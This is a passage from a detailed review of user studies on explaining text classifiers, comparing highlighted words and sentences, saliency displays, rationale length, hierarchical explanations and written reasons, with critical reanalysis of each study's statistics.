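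The extra 15 seconds per article were also significant. Participants said they spent time learning how the aids worked, compared the highlights with decisions they had already made, and read more closely when the confidence was low or few sentences were highlighted. Such extra time could be useful, but here it did not lead to a clear gain in accuracy.

### What the participants took the colours to mean

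Twelve of the 30 participants thought a brighter sentence contained more keywords related to the topic. This is only partly right, because a sentence with one word of weight 3 can be as bright as a sentence with three words of weight 1. Someone who expects brightness to show the number of keywords may dismiss a bright sentence that has only one, even though that word's weight makes it bright. The argument about intent does not cover this mistake, because these participants had guessed at a mechanism and got it slightly wrong rather than imagining a human reader.

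The highlights changed how 16 people read. Some started with the marked sentences or spent more time on them, and some read nothing else. A few mistakes came from skipping unmarked sentences with important information. The instructions probably encouraged this, because a video told participants that unmarked sentences "contain no evidence". But an unmarked sentence may add a little support, or contain the best reason to reject the topic.

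Two participants avoided the highlights whenever the classifier's confidence was low because they thought an unsure system was not worth consulting. Qu and colleagues call this counterproductive, since the marked sentence may still be the most relevant part of the abstract. Another 18 participants struggled with borderline articles because, with confidence near 50% and few coloured sentences, they felt they got almost no help. People most need help with these articles, but the display rule highlights the fewest sentences in them.

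In ten cases, a poor highlight made people trust the aids less, and one participant stopped using the system after seeing obvious mistakes. It is reasonable to suspect a label when its highlight is poor, but the label may still be right. The classifier may have based the correct topic on an odd sentence or on evidence that the display didn't mark.

Twenty-five people said they used the highlights to question the classifier's predictions. One concluded that the system was wrong whenever its most influential sentences didn't make sense to them. Others found a topic word in a sentence about future research, which meant the article itself was about something else. This was the best use of highlights reported in the interviews, and it was common. Yet participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong topics, so they often missed errors even when they were looking for them.

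The interviews suggest why. Some people accepted a wrong topic because they saw high confidence and familiar keywords in the highlighted sentences, and did not check the context. A classifier that counts words makes the same mistake. When a person and a model both rely on keywords, highlighting those keywords reinforces the error instead of exposing it. Twenty-three participants also used the highlights to double-check their own decisions, which works badly in such cases because the person and the model agree through relying on the same keywords.

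Sixteen participants used the highlights to decide what to learn. One noticed that "plasma" often appeared in brightly highlighted sentences for haematology, the study of blood, and took it as a sign of that topic. Others looked up unfamiliar terms because they were in a highlighted sentence. This can help someone new to a field, but a highlight shows that the model associates a word with a topic, and a doctor might not make the same association. These classifiers made many errors, so readers could learn the wrong things from them.

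Participants preferred different aids for checking a decision. One found the confidence scores clearer, while another felt more secure seeing the key evidence. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), which also used medical documents, people rated highlighted words no higher than about 3 out of 5 and consistently found the model's probability helpful. Those words were chosen by attention weights, so the ratings may have little bearing on better-chosen sentences.

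### Seeing the colour and judging the importance

Even a reader who knows what the colours stand for has to judge a word's importance from its shade. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how accurately people do this. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with a shade of red behind each word, and told them that the colours came from a model that classified sentiment. Workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

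The colours were in fact random and differed for each person, so any word could appear in any shade. This made it possible to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. If people based their ratings only on the colour, nothing else about the word should affect them. A statistical model estimated the effect of each factor while allowing for workers who generally gave high or low ratings.

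Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly understood the display. But several other things affected the ratings as well:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a wider range of colours leaves people less sure what the maximum looks like.
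- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences, perhaps because people were holding back high scores at the start.
- A word's rank mattered in addition to its own shade, so the same red seemed less important next to darker words.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if people were partly reporting what they themselves found important.

One worker's comment shows the influence of personal opinion. The full stop at the end of "Room was amazing." had a red background marking it as important, but the worker lowered its rating to 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. A real classifier might well depend on punctuation.

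Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran two more versions with sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows which factors had a significant effect under the ordinary colour display:

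| Factor | Reviews, random colours (50 people) | German, random colours (25) | Reviews, real attributions (60) | Wikipedia, random colours (64) | Wikipedia, SHAP (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated exposure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rank among the colours | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |

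Only word length had an effect every time. The evidence for an effect of repeated exposure is also fairly good, although in the German version the ratings levelled off after about half the sentences. Sentence length had no significant effect in three of the five experiments, including the two later ones, so it is a weak basis for redesigning a display.

### Two attempts at a correction

In the experiment with real attributions, Schuff and colleagues also compared the ordinary colours with two alternatives. One was a bar chart in which every word had a bar of the same width, on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. This removed the effect of word length, because long words no longer had a larger coloured area.

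The other alternative kept the colours but adjusted them. The statistical model from the first experiment predicted which words people would overrate or underrate, and a program repeatedly lightened or darkened the words until the predicted error was small. With the adjusted colours, ratings no longer drifted over the session, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the drift under the ordinary colours was not significant in that experiment. The adjustment also replaced the original effect of word length with a different one that distorted the ratings just as much. Most other biases remained under both alternatives, including the effect of rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to remove.

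Both alternatives also failed to address people's opinions about what ought to matter. Schuff and colleagues suspect that these opinions vary too much between individuals for one general correction, and suggest estimating them for each person.

### Neighbouring words

The Wikipedia study tested whether the colour of one word changes how people judge the word beside it. In "New York", for example, a dark "New" might make "York" seem more important. Jacovi and colleagues used the same rating question and distinguished neighbours that form a common phrase with the rated word from those that do not.

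When colours were random, readers' importance rating for a word moved towards the colour of its left neighbour if the word had a medium shade and the two formed a phrase, an effect psychologists call assimilation. If the two did not form a phrase, a word's rating moved away from the neighbour's colour (contrast), so a pale word looked even less important beside an unrelated dark one.

When the colours came from SHAP, only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect. The effect was assimilation for words with low attributions and contrast for words with medium ones. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differed from those with random colours because SHAP values within a sentence depend on one another, while random colours do not. They call the study a "proof of existence", meaning that neighbours can influence readers in a common kind of display, but the size and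 direction of the effect may differ elsewhere. Designers can't yet use these results to predict which words people will misjudge.

### What may apply to whole sentences

All of these experiments used colours on words, and they measured ratings of importance, not decisions about labels. The effect of word length is the most likely to carry over to sentences, if it is caused by the size of the coloured area. A 40-word sentence covers far more of the screen than a five-word one, so people may give it more weight at the same shade. A small bar of fixed size in the margin beside each sentence would avoid this problem in the same way as the bar chart, but it would need its own test.

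Contrast between neighbours could also affect how readers judge highlighted sentences. A moderately important sentence may look unimportant next to a very bright one, and two sentences that continue the same complaint may seem to be the same colour. Using a single shade for all highlighted sentences would avoid these errors, but it would not show how much weight each sentence has.

The worker who discounted the full stop may be the most serious warning for sentence highlights. If a classifier responds to the plot summary in sentence C, an accurate display has to mark C, but some readers will decide that a plot summary cannot have mattered much. They would then underrate the one piece of information from which they could have learned that the model judges reviews differently than they do.

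## Are whole sentences better than highlighted words, and how much text should be shown?

Highlighting a tenth of an average film review from Zafar and colleagues' experiments can mean marking one sentence of about 23 words, or 23 separate words spread over the page. Readers may learn different things from the two displays, even though both mark the same amount of text.

### What a sentence keeps and what it hides

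Zafar and colleagues give several reasons to prefer sentences to single words. A word shown alone loses the context that gives it meaning. Many of the top-ranked words are also redundant, so "dull", "boring" and "tedious" might take up three places despite meaning nearly the same thing. Sentences are easier to read because the reader doesn't have to jump between scattered words. A text also has fewer sentences than words to rank, which partly explains why sentences usually did better in their tests with retrained classifiers.

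BERT splits uncommon words into fragments, so "ailments" becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents", each with its own attribution. For their word display, Zafar and colleagues averaged the attributions of each word's fragments and showed readers only the resulting colour. If the fragments of "ailments" had attributions of 0.3, 0 and 0, the word would get 0.1, although adding them up would give 0.3.

How much the context matters depends on the classifier. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) took the most important phrase in each film review and put its words back into the text at random positions, repeating this 100 times per review. BERT's score for its label fell by an average of 0.12 on one collection of reviews and 0.10 on another, compared with 0.05 or less for two older kinds of network. All the words were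 still there, so BERT must have relied partly on their arrangement, which highlighting separate words doesn't show. The same probably applies to current language models, which the study didn't test, because they also process words in context.

Highlighting a whole sentence can also hide which words the classifier used. One example is the insurance-agent sentence, which a classifier in the film-genre study took as evidence of crime: "Leonard Hoffman is an L.A. insurance agent with a problem on his hands." Qu and colleagues had trained their classifiers without very common words, so six of the 13 coloured words ("is", "an", "with", "a", "on" and "his") could not have affected the score.

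Qu and colleagues suspected the word "agent" but didn't confirm it, although a logistic regression has one weight for each word that they could have checked. Participants had no way to check, and they might just as reasonably have suspected "insurance", which suggests fraud, or "problem".

If Qu and colleagues are right that "agent" caused the mistake, highlighting that word alone would have identified the cause. But it could also have made the "Crime" label look more plausible, because crime films often feature federal agents. Readers need to see "insurance" next to "agent" for the mistake to be obvious. The whole sentence is therefore more useful for checking the label, though the single word is better for learning what the classifier responds to.

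A sentence can also contain evidence for both labels. In the invented sentence "The photography is lovely, but the story is a bore", "bore" might add 3 points to the score for "negative" while "lovely" takes away 2. The sentence's total would be 1, so it would rank below a sentence with one mild complaint worth 1.5, even though "bore" would come first in a list of words. If the display marked the whole sentence as support for "negative", it would highlight the praise as well.

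### People labelling reviews and articles

Zafar and colleagues compared the two displays in an experiment on Toloka, a website for paid labelling tasks. One group labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another labelled extracts from Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral in tone. Each person labelled 50 texts with highlighted words, highlighted sentences or no highlights. The highlights covered 10% of the text and came from BERT classifiers that were right 92% of the time on film reviews and 94% on Wikipedia articles.

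| | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: seconds per text | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 87% | 42 | 62% | 46 |
| Words | 80% | 42 | 61% | 63 |
| Sentences | 84% | 42 | 65% | 41 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences led to "significantly better human intelligibility" than words, as measured by time and accuracy. Their accuracy tests don't support the word "significantly". Because they were comparing three pairs of conditions, they lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.017. The difference in accuracy between words and sentences did not meet that threshold for film reviews (p = 0.03) or Wikipedia (p = 0.10). On Wikipedia, the three conditions taken together did not differ significantly either (p = 0.19).

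The three conditions differed on film reviews (p = 0.001), but mainly because people shown highlighted words did worse than people shown no highlights. The three-point gap between sentences and no highlights is small enough to be due to chance.

Sentences beat words by four points on both tasks, which is better evidence than a gap on one task. Pooling the two results would give a significant difference if every answer were independent. But answers from the same person may not be independent, and the 750 answers in the sentence group for film reviews came from 15 people who gave 50 each. The other groups had 12 to 15 people, so two or three careless participants in one group could account for a gap of four points.

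The difference in time is also uncertain. On the Wikipedia texts, people shown highlighted words took about 22 seconds longer per text than people shown highlighted sentences, but times varied so much between participants that a rough test on the published averages gives p = 0.07.

Zafar and colleagues also combined accuracy and time by measuring how much information about the true label a person's answers provide per second. On film reviews, this was 0.009 bits per second with highlighted sentences and 0.005 with highlighted words. The gap is large compared with the differences between participants, so it is the study's best evidence for sentences over words. However, people who saw no highlights also provided 0.009 bits per second.

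Zafar and colleagues suggest that sentences help on hard tasks but not on easy ones, because people shown sentences scored slightly higher than people shown no highlights on Wikipedia articles and slightly lower on film reviews. Two tasks are too few to establish this, and neither difference is clear. The Wikipedia scores are also low. In the full collection, 71% of the articles belong to the larger class. If the 50 articles in the survey had the same mix, a person who always gave the more common answer would have scored 71%, which is higher than all three groups scored.

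Participants judged the text themselves and did not have to predict the classifier's output. Zafar and colleagues defend this choice because the classifiers' labels nearly always matched the true labels, and because in practice people often use explanations to check a label. Both points are fair, but a person can label a review correctly without learning anything about BERT, so the results don't show whether either display helped people understand it. The results are also weak evidence about whether the displays help people catch errors, because a classifier that is right more than 90% of the time makes few errors.

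The program cut a sentence's highlight short if it would have taken the highlighting above 10% of the text, which probably affected the sentence group. In an average film review, 10% is about one average sentence, so many participants must have seen a highlight that stopped partway through a sentence. This kept the amount of colour equal in both groups, but it took away some of the continuity that sentences are supposed to have.

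Hong and Roth's later test also favoured sentences over words, but its predictor was a language model that had not seen the passage.

### Extracts of different lengths

Zafar and colleagues kept the amount of highlighting fixed at 10%. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* varied it, using a select-then-predict model called LimitedInk that selects whatever share of the text the developer asks for. Developers of earlier models of this kind usually aimed for the shortest selection that still gave the right label, because they assumed that people find short explanations easier to understand.

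LimitedInk selects words, although its training rewards selections that form continuous phrases. The researchers took 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly and made extracts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each. For comparison, they made extracts of the same lengths from randomly chosen stretches of text. They replaced everything else with ellipses of random length to hide the review's length. Then 110 crowd workers guessed whether the full review was positive or negative, and nobody saw the same review twice.

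With 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's extracts and 63% of the time with random ones. The table shows F1 scores for recognising the negative reviews:

| Share of the review shown | LimitedInk's selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The paper concludes that the shortest extracts are not the best for human understanding, and that developers need to balance brevity against enough information. It suggests that around 40% of the text gives people most of what they need. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only film reviews and one selection model.

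The main conclusion is sound, but the evidence on the shortest extracts (10%) is weaker. People did no better with these extracts than with random text, but the study doesn't show that they did worse. Each figure comes from about 585 guesses, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. The paper reports a significant difference at this length (p = 0.02), but that test compared how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right.

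The levelling off at 40% is also uncertain. For positive reviews, the F1 score still rose from 0.81 with 40% of the text shown to 0.85 with 50%. Nobody in the study saw more than half of a review, so these scores can't be compared with a score for the full text.

The model's own results are also evidence against very short selections. The researchers trained LimitedInk at all five lengths on five tasks, including film reviews and fact-checking. The best length was 50% of the text for three tasks, 40% for one and 30% for one. On film reviews, the model had an F1 score of 0.90 with half of the text, close to the 0.91 of a model that read all of it.

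Short extracts can leave out words that change the meaning of the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a selection that covers a fifth of a sentence keeps "life-affirming" but omits the "not" before it. Whole sentences would usually avoid this problem, so a reader may learn more from three complete sentences than from the same number of words in fragments, though the study did not test this.

How much text people need also depends on the question. In the reading exams of Perez and colleagues, the selected sentences made up only 18% of the passage, but reading them improved people's accuracy about 70% as much as reading the whole passage did, compared with reading none of it. An exam question usually concerns one or two facts, and a program can look for sentences about them, whereas the verdict of a film review may depend on the balance of many remarks.

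These figures don't show how much of a text to highlight when the rest is still visible. A reader who sees three highlighted sentences in a full review can read the rest if she is unsure. The highlights mostly save her time by showing where to start, and they save less as more of the text is highlighted. In a review of 32 sentences, 40% would be about 13 sentences. The LimitedInk results apply more directly to displays that replace the document, such as a list of extracts in an email alert.

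### Enough evidence, or all of it

Showing a fixed percentage of the text does not account for how much evidence a document contains. One alternative is a minimal selection, which includes just enough text to support the label. Another is a complete selection, which includes all the text that supports it. In the three-sentence review where either A or B is enough for "negative", a minimal selection contains one of them and a complete selection contains both.

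Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, argue that some tasks need an explanation that marks all the relevant text. Their example is a website that removes comments containing personal attacks. Suppose a comment contains three insults and the system marks only one. The moderator sees only part of the problem, which makes a fair decision harder. The commenter may conclude that the other two insults were acceptable, when the system left them out only because one was enough for its decision.

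They built a model that looks for such leftovers. To the design of Lei and colleagues, in which a predictor sees only the words that a generator selects, they added a second predictor that receives only the words left out. This adversarial predictor tries to detect an attack in the leftovers, and the generator tries to leave it nothing to detect. The generator's training cost gets one extra term:

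penalty = [f₂(left-out text) − f₂(blank text)]²

Here f₂ is the second predictor's score for "attack". If the leftovers contain no evidence, the second predictor should give them the same score as a blank comment, and the penalty is zero.

Suppose a comment contains two six-word insults, and either is enough for the first predictor. Once the generator has selected one, selecting the other doesn't make the prediction more accurate. Without the second predictor, selecting it adds 0.006 to the loss (at the settings Carton and colleagues used), so the generator should leave it out. Now suppose the second predictor is added, and it scores the remaining insult 0.9 and a blank comment 0.05. Leaving the insult out adds (0.9 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.72 to the loss, while selecting it adds only 0.015 at the settings for this version, so the generator should select both insults.

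The second predictor could use the gaps in the leftover text, instead of the remaining words, to identify abusive comments, because the generator mostly removes insults. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues swapped the pattern of gaps between comments for about half of each training batch. A harmless comment might then have the gaps of an abusive one, so the predictor could no longer rely on them.

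Students had marked words in Wikipedia comments as personal attacks. With the second predictor, the model selected 58% of those words, up from 49% without it. The share of its selected words that students had also marked stayed at 48%. The model labelled comments equally accurately with and without the second predictor.

The gain was smaller than we would expect from the argument. The model found at least part of 87% of the insults with the second predictor and 86% without it. Adding the predictor mostly made the model select more words from insults it had already found. The simpler model was already selecting more than it needed. When Carton and colleagues removed its selected phrases one at a time, 65% turned out to be unnecessary for an accurate prediction. They think the generator includes extra phrases because it can't reliably identify the ones the predictor needs.

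Carton and colleagues did not test the model with users, and they warned that explanations might make people overconfident in its predictions. In their later toxicity experiment, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between complete highlights, partial highlights and keywords. The experiment did not have commenters revise their own comments, the task for which complete highlights seem most useful.

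Whether a selection is minimal or complete also affects the choice between words and sentences. Zafar and colleagues show a hostile review of a television drama in which the important words are spread over the whole text. Highlighting all of those words would produce many small marks, while highlighting every sentence that contains one might colour nearly the entire review. This helps explain why they had to remove much more text to change BERT's label when they removed whole sentences. Highlighting every relevant sentence therefore works best when the evidence is concentrated in a few places, as in a long article with two or three relevant statements.

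### Sentences that open into words

A display can highlight both sentences and words. It could first mark the sentence about the insurance agent, then darken the word "agent" when the reader clicks on the sentence. This would be easy for Qu and colleagues' classifiers, because each word has a fixed weight. It is harder for a network such as BERT, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

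Chen and colleagues developed a method called HEDGE for this kind of model. It starts with the whole text, cuts it into two pieces, then cuts one of those pieces, and continues until only single words are left. To decide where to cut, it measures how strongly two neighbouring pieces depend on each other:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Here f is the model's score for its predicted label when the input contains both pieces, one of them or neither. HEDGE averages the interaction over versions of the text with and without other nearby pieces, and cuts the text where this average is lowest.

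In the three-sentence review, A and B had the same Shapley values whether either one was enough for the label or both were necessary. Their interactions are different:

- If either sentence is enough, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7.
- If both are necessary, it is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7.

In the first case, HEDGE would immediately separate A from the rest of the review. In the second, it would first split off the plot summary, C, and keep A and B together. A display could label the result "either sentence is enough" or "only together", so readers would know what to expect if someone deleted one of the two sentences.

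At each step, HEDGE also scores the importance of each new piece. It runs the model on that piece alone and subtracts the highest score for any other label from the score for the predicted label. In one example, a classifier labels the phrase "a waste of good performance" negative. LIME highlights "waste", while HEDGE highlights "waste of good", which shows that the model did not treat "good" as praise. In another, BERT correctly labels a review positive and an older network labels it negative. HEDGE shows that BERT treated "not a bad" as a unit, while the older network relied on "bad" without connecting it to "not".

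Scores at different levels can be confusing because they don't add up. Suppose again that A and B are both necessary for the label "negative". Together they have an importance of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Alone, each scores 0.2 for "negative" and 0.8 for "positive", so its importance is −0.6. A reader who opened the pair would see that each sentence appears to support "positive", even though the pair is strong evidence for "negative". The display would have to explain that the evidence comes from the combination. Adding up word attributions within each sentence, as in the indirect SHAP method, avoids this problem, but the totals don't show which words depend on each other.

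Chen and colleagues tested their explanations on nine crowd workers, using 100 film reviews. The workers saw each review with a highly ranked word or phrase from each of several methods, and guessed the model's label from each explanation. With the older network, their guesses matched the model's label 89% of the time for HEDGE, 85% for LIME and 56% for a version of SHAP. A phrase such as "waste of good" reveals the label, so the test mostly shows that HEDGE finds phrases with a clear sentiment. If each percentage comes from 100 guesses, the difference between HEDGE and LIME could easily be due to chance.

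The workers also saw only one phrase from HEDGE, never the hierarchy. Chen and colleagues limited the phrase to five words because they thought longer ones would not be user-friendly. The workers' guesses matched BERT's label only 75% of the time, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be harder to interpret. But BERT also depends more on how words are arranged, so five words may have been too few to show what it used.

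It is therefore still unknown whether people would benefit from opening a sentence to see its words. They would probably use the feature, since participants in the film-genre study kept the clickable highlights switched on for 61% to 62% of the time.

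## How do selected sentences compare with written reasons, edited texts and similar cases?

A display of highlighted words or sentences can contain only what the document's author wrote. Other kinds of explanation add something from outside the document. Suppose a classifier labels this invented review of a comedy negative: "The director has made five comedies. The cast is excellent. I checked my watch four times." A developer could explain the label in at least four formats:

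- Selected sentence: "I checked my watch four times."
- Free-text reason: "The reviewer was bored. He praises the cast but never mentions laughing, as people who enjoy a comedy usually do."
- Minimally edited text: "The director has made five comedies. The cast is excellent. I laughed out loud four times." The classifier labels this version positive.
- Similar labelled case: "Fine actors, but I kept looking at the clock." This review comes from the training data. Its true label is negative, and the classifier also labels it negative.

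### What each format can express

A reader can find the selected sentence in the review and check it in context. But the sentence does not state the rule that people check their watches when they are bored, and it cannot show that the review never mentions laughing. It also gives no reason against the label "positive". A second colour could mark the praise for the cast as evidence for that label, but the reader still wouldn't know why the classifier gave the praise less weight.

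The free-text reason covers the rule, the missing laughter and the praise in two sentences, but a written reason can be wrong about the review, the classifier or both. This classifier may have learned that the word "watch" is common in hostile reviews, and the written reason would sound just as good even if nothing in the classifier corresponded to boredom or laughter.

Of the four formats, only the edited text shows a change that flips the label. A written reason might include a prediction about such a change, but someone would have to test it. Edits can also expose a misreading. If replacing "watch" with "phone" made the label positive, the reader would learn that the classifier depended on the word and failed to detect the boredom. But other edits, such as adding "I loved every minute", might also flip the label, and the edited text doesn't explain why either change works.

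The similar case adds evidence about how well the classifier handles reviews like this one. If the clock review were favourable and the classifier had mislabelled it, the reader would have good reason to doubt the label on the watch review too. But the reader has to work out what makes the two reviews similar, which could be the boredom or the praise for the actors.

Highlights can express a little more if they mark connections between words. In fact-checking, the input contains a claim and some evidence, and Sun points out that highlighting the single word "Rodney" does not show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence. A method that scores pairs of words can show this match, but the reader still has to judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim about Rodney.

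### Highlights and written reasons on the same news items

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared highlights and written reasons directly. Their participants, 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists, judged how truthful eight news items were, first alone and then with a rating from a simulated AI system. The ratings were right for six items and wrong for two. Each participant used one of three versions:

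- The first showed only the AI rating (134 crowd workers and 8 journalists).
- The second added a readability score and two colours of highlighting, one for passages relevant to the article's credibility and one for emotional language (140 and 9).
- The third added a short written reason to the rating (132 and 10).

Across all versions, the AI ratings raised accuracy from 73% to 82% among crowd workers and from 88% to 89% among journalists. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written reasons helped crowd workers the most and brought them close to the journalists.

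They support this by comparing journalists with crowd workers within each version. Journalists were significantly more accurate when both groups saw highlights (p = 0.02) but not when both saw written reasons (p = 0.32). However, the difference was also not significant when both saw only the AI rating (p = 0.06), and no version had more than ten journalists, so the study could easily have missed a real gap. To show that written reasons work better than highlights, we would need to compare the crowd workers who saw written reasons with those who saw highlights.

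People's ratings do not clearly favour either highlights or written reasons. Crowd workers found the system easier to understand with highlights than with the AI rating alone, and gave the highest ratings to written reasons. Both also raised their trust in the system, with no significant difference between them. Schmitt and colleagues warn that explanations can lead crowd workers to trust the system blindly when it is wrong, a problem that affected journalists less.

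The two formats also gave readers different information. The researchers made all the explanations by hand, and the written reasons could draw on fact-checking websites and other sources outside the article. If an article contains an invented quotation, readers can learn from a written reason that the person never said it, while a highlight can only mark the quotation. Written reasons have this advantage only if somebody knows the fact. Schmitt and colleagues call their written reasons an idealised version of what a future system might produce, so the experiment shows little about explanations that a model generates itself, which may be wrong or unfaithful.

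### Highlights on reviews and arguments on exam questions

A larger study used the two formats for different tasks, so it allows only an indirect comparison. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed the task under each condition.

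Everyone who had help saw a RoBERTa model's answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues chose the items so that the model was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the exam questions. On the reviews, some participants also saw highlights selected by LIME. On the exam questions, they saw arguments of at most two sentences. When the model's answer was right, one of the researchers took the argument from the preparation book and shortened it. When the answer was wrong, the researcher wrote a plausible argument. The arguments therefore contained no information about how RoBERTa reached its answers.

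Neither format significantly improved accuracy over showing only the model's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. The differences on book reviews and exam questions were not significant either.

Both formats sometimes made wrong advice more persuasive. When the model was wrong, people who saw explanations for its answer did worse on beer reviews and exam questions than people who saw only its answer and confidence. On book reviews, they did about 5% better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people may have learned to rely on it less. The kind of errors a model makes may therefore matter as much as the format of its explanations.

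The study also tested showing evidence against the model's label. One display marked support for "positive" in one colour and support for "negative" in another. Without the second colour, a reader could stop at a positive opening sentence and miss a negative ending. In a pilot with beer reviews, the second colour reduced overreliance but also made people less accurate when the model was right. In the main study, showing evidence for one side or both led to similar accuracy on all three tasks. The exam questions had arguments for two answers instead of two colours.

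Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine the benefits of both displays by adding the second colour only when the model's confidence was below about 89%. For each type of review, half of the 50 items fell below this level, including seven of the model's eight errors. People agreed with the model less often on the uncertain items, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The researchers point out that doubting the model is not enough, because people still have to find the right answer.

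One condition came close to a selected-sentence explanation. One of the researchers chose a single convincing passage for each label, instead of the scattered phrases that LIME highlights, and the published example highlights whole sentences. People rated these passages as more useful than LIME's highlights. On beer reviews, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% for LIME's. But the accuracy of people's decisions did not differ significantly.

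### Reasons that state what a post implies

Written reasons may help more when the difficulty lies in what a text implies. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 online posts. Ten were easy, ten contained subtle prejudice, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The reason given for a toxic post named the targeted group and stated the implied stereotype. For a harmless post containing swearing about the rain, the reason could be "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate."

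Reasons written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic, and 4.7 points overall. Reasons written by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points, and 60% of its reasons for those posts were correct. One of its reasons described a toxic post as harmless. Only 39.8% of the workers who saw that reason judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

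A fourth group of workers saw only one or two words naming the targeted group, such as a nationality or religion. This did not make them more accurate, but it slowed them by about four seconds per post, nearly as much as the full reasons did. They were also more likely to find the task mentally demanding than workers who saw full reasons (56% versus 41%). Naming the group apparently made people search for a prejudice without helping them recognise it. Highlighting a phrase may have the same problem, since it also points to something in the post without explaining what is wrong with it.

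Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies of highlights, including the toxicity experiment in which highlighting did not improve accuracy. This comparison is indirect and favours written reasons. The experts' reasons were always right, whereas the toxicity experiment deliberately used comments that its model often got wrong. The posts in *BIASX* were also chosen partly because their prejudice was subtle, so readers had more to gain from having it stated. A fair test would use the same posts and labels for both formats and include some wrong labels.

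### Retrieved passages and written answers

Fact-checking offers a closer comparison between source text and written reasons. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people wrote statements to fool other players. Sixteen people worked without help, and four other groups of 16 saw one of the following:

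- the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program found in Wikipedia
- a verdict from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with a short written reason
- two reasons from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false
- both the ten paragraphs and ChatGPT's verdict with its reason

ChatGPT had read the same ten paragraphs before writing, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. Overall, people were 59% accurate without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the written reasons. Reading the paragraphs took an average of 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for the reasons. The two formats look equally helpful until we separate the claims by whether ChatGPT was right:

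| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and written reason | 87% | 35% |
| Reasons for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and written reason | 87% | 43% |

People did worse when they saw a wrong verdict on a claim and a written reason for it than when they had no help. They misjudged 65% of these claims, compared with 51% without help and 46% with the paragraphs.

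As with the highlights in *HoT*, whether written reasons help more than paragraphs depends on how often the model is right. If people kept the accuracies in the table, written reasons would lead to more correct decisions once ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right on 950 of 1,000 claims, people would judge about 844 claims correctly with written reasons and 778 with paragraphs. But with written reasons they would misjudge about 33 of the 50 claims that the model got wrong, compared with 23 with paragraphs. Newer models may also write more convincing reasons for wrong answers, which would make those errors harder to catch.

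These results only partly apply to selected sentences. The paragraphs came from outside the claim and averaged 188 words each, so people had nearly 1,900 words to search. Three highlighted sentences would take far less time to read. People who saw only paragraphs also didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, so part of the harm from the written reasons may come from the verdict. A classifier always shows its label next to the highlighted sentences.

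When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy was 54% among people who saw only the paragraphs and 43% among those who also saw its verdict and reason. With 16 people per group, that difference could be chance. Still, having the source text did not reliably protect people from ChatGPT's wrong answers. People who saw everything also took slightly longer than those who saw only the paragraphs, so they had not simply read the short reason and skipped the rest.

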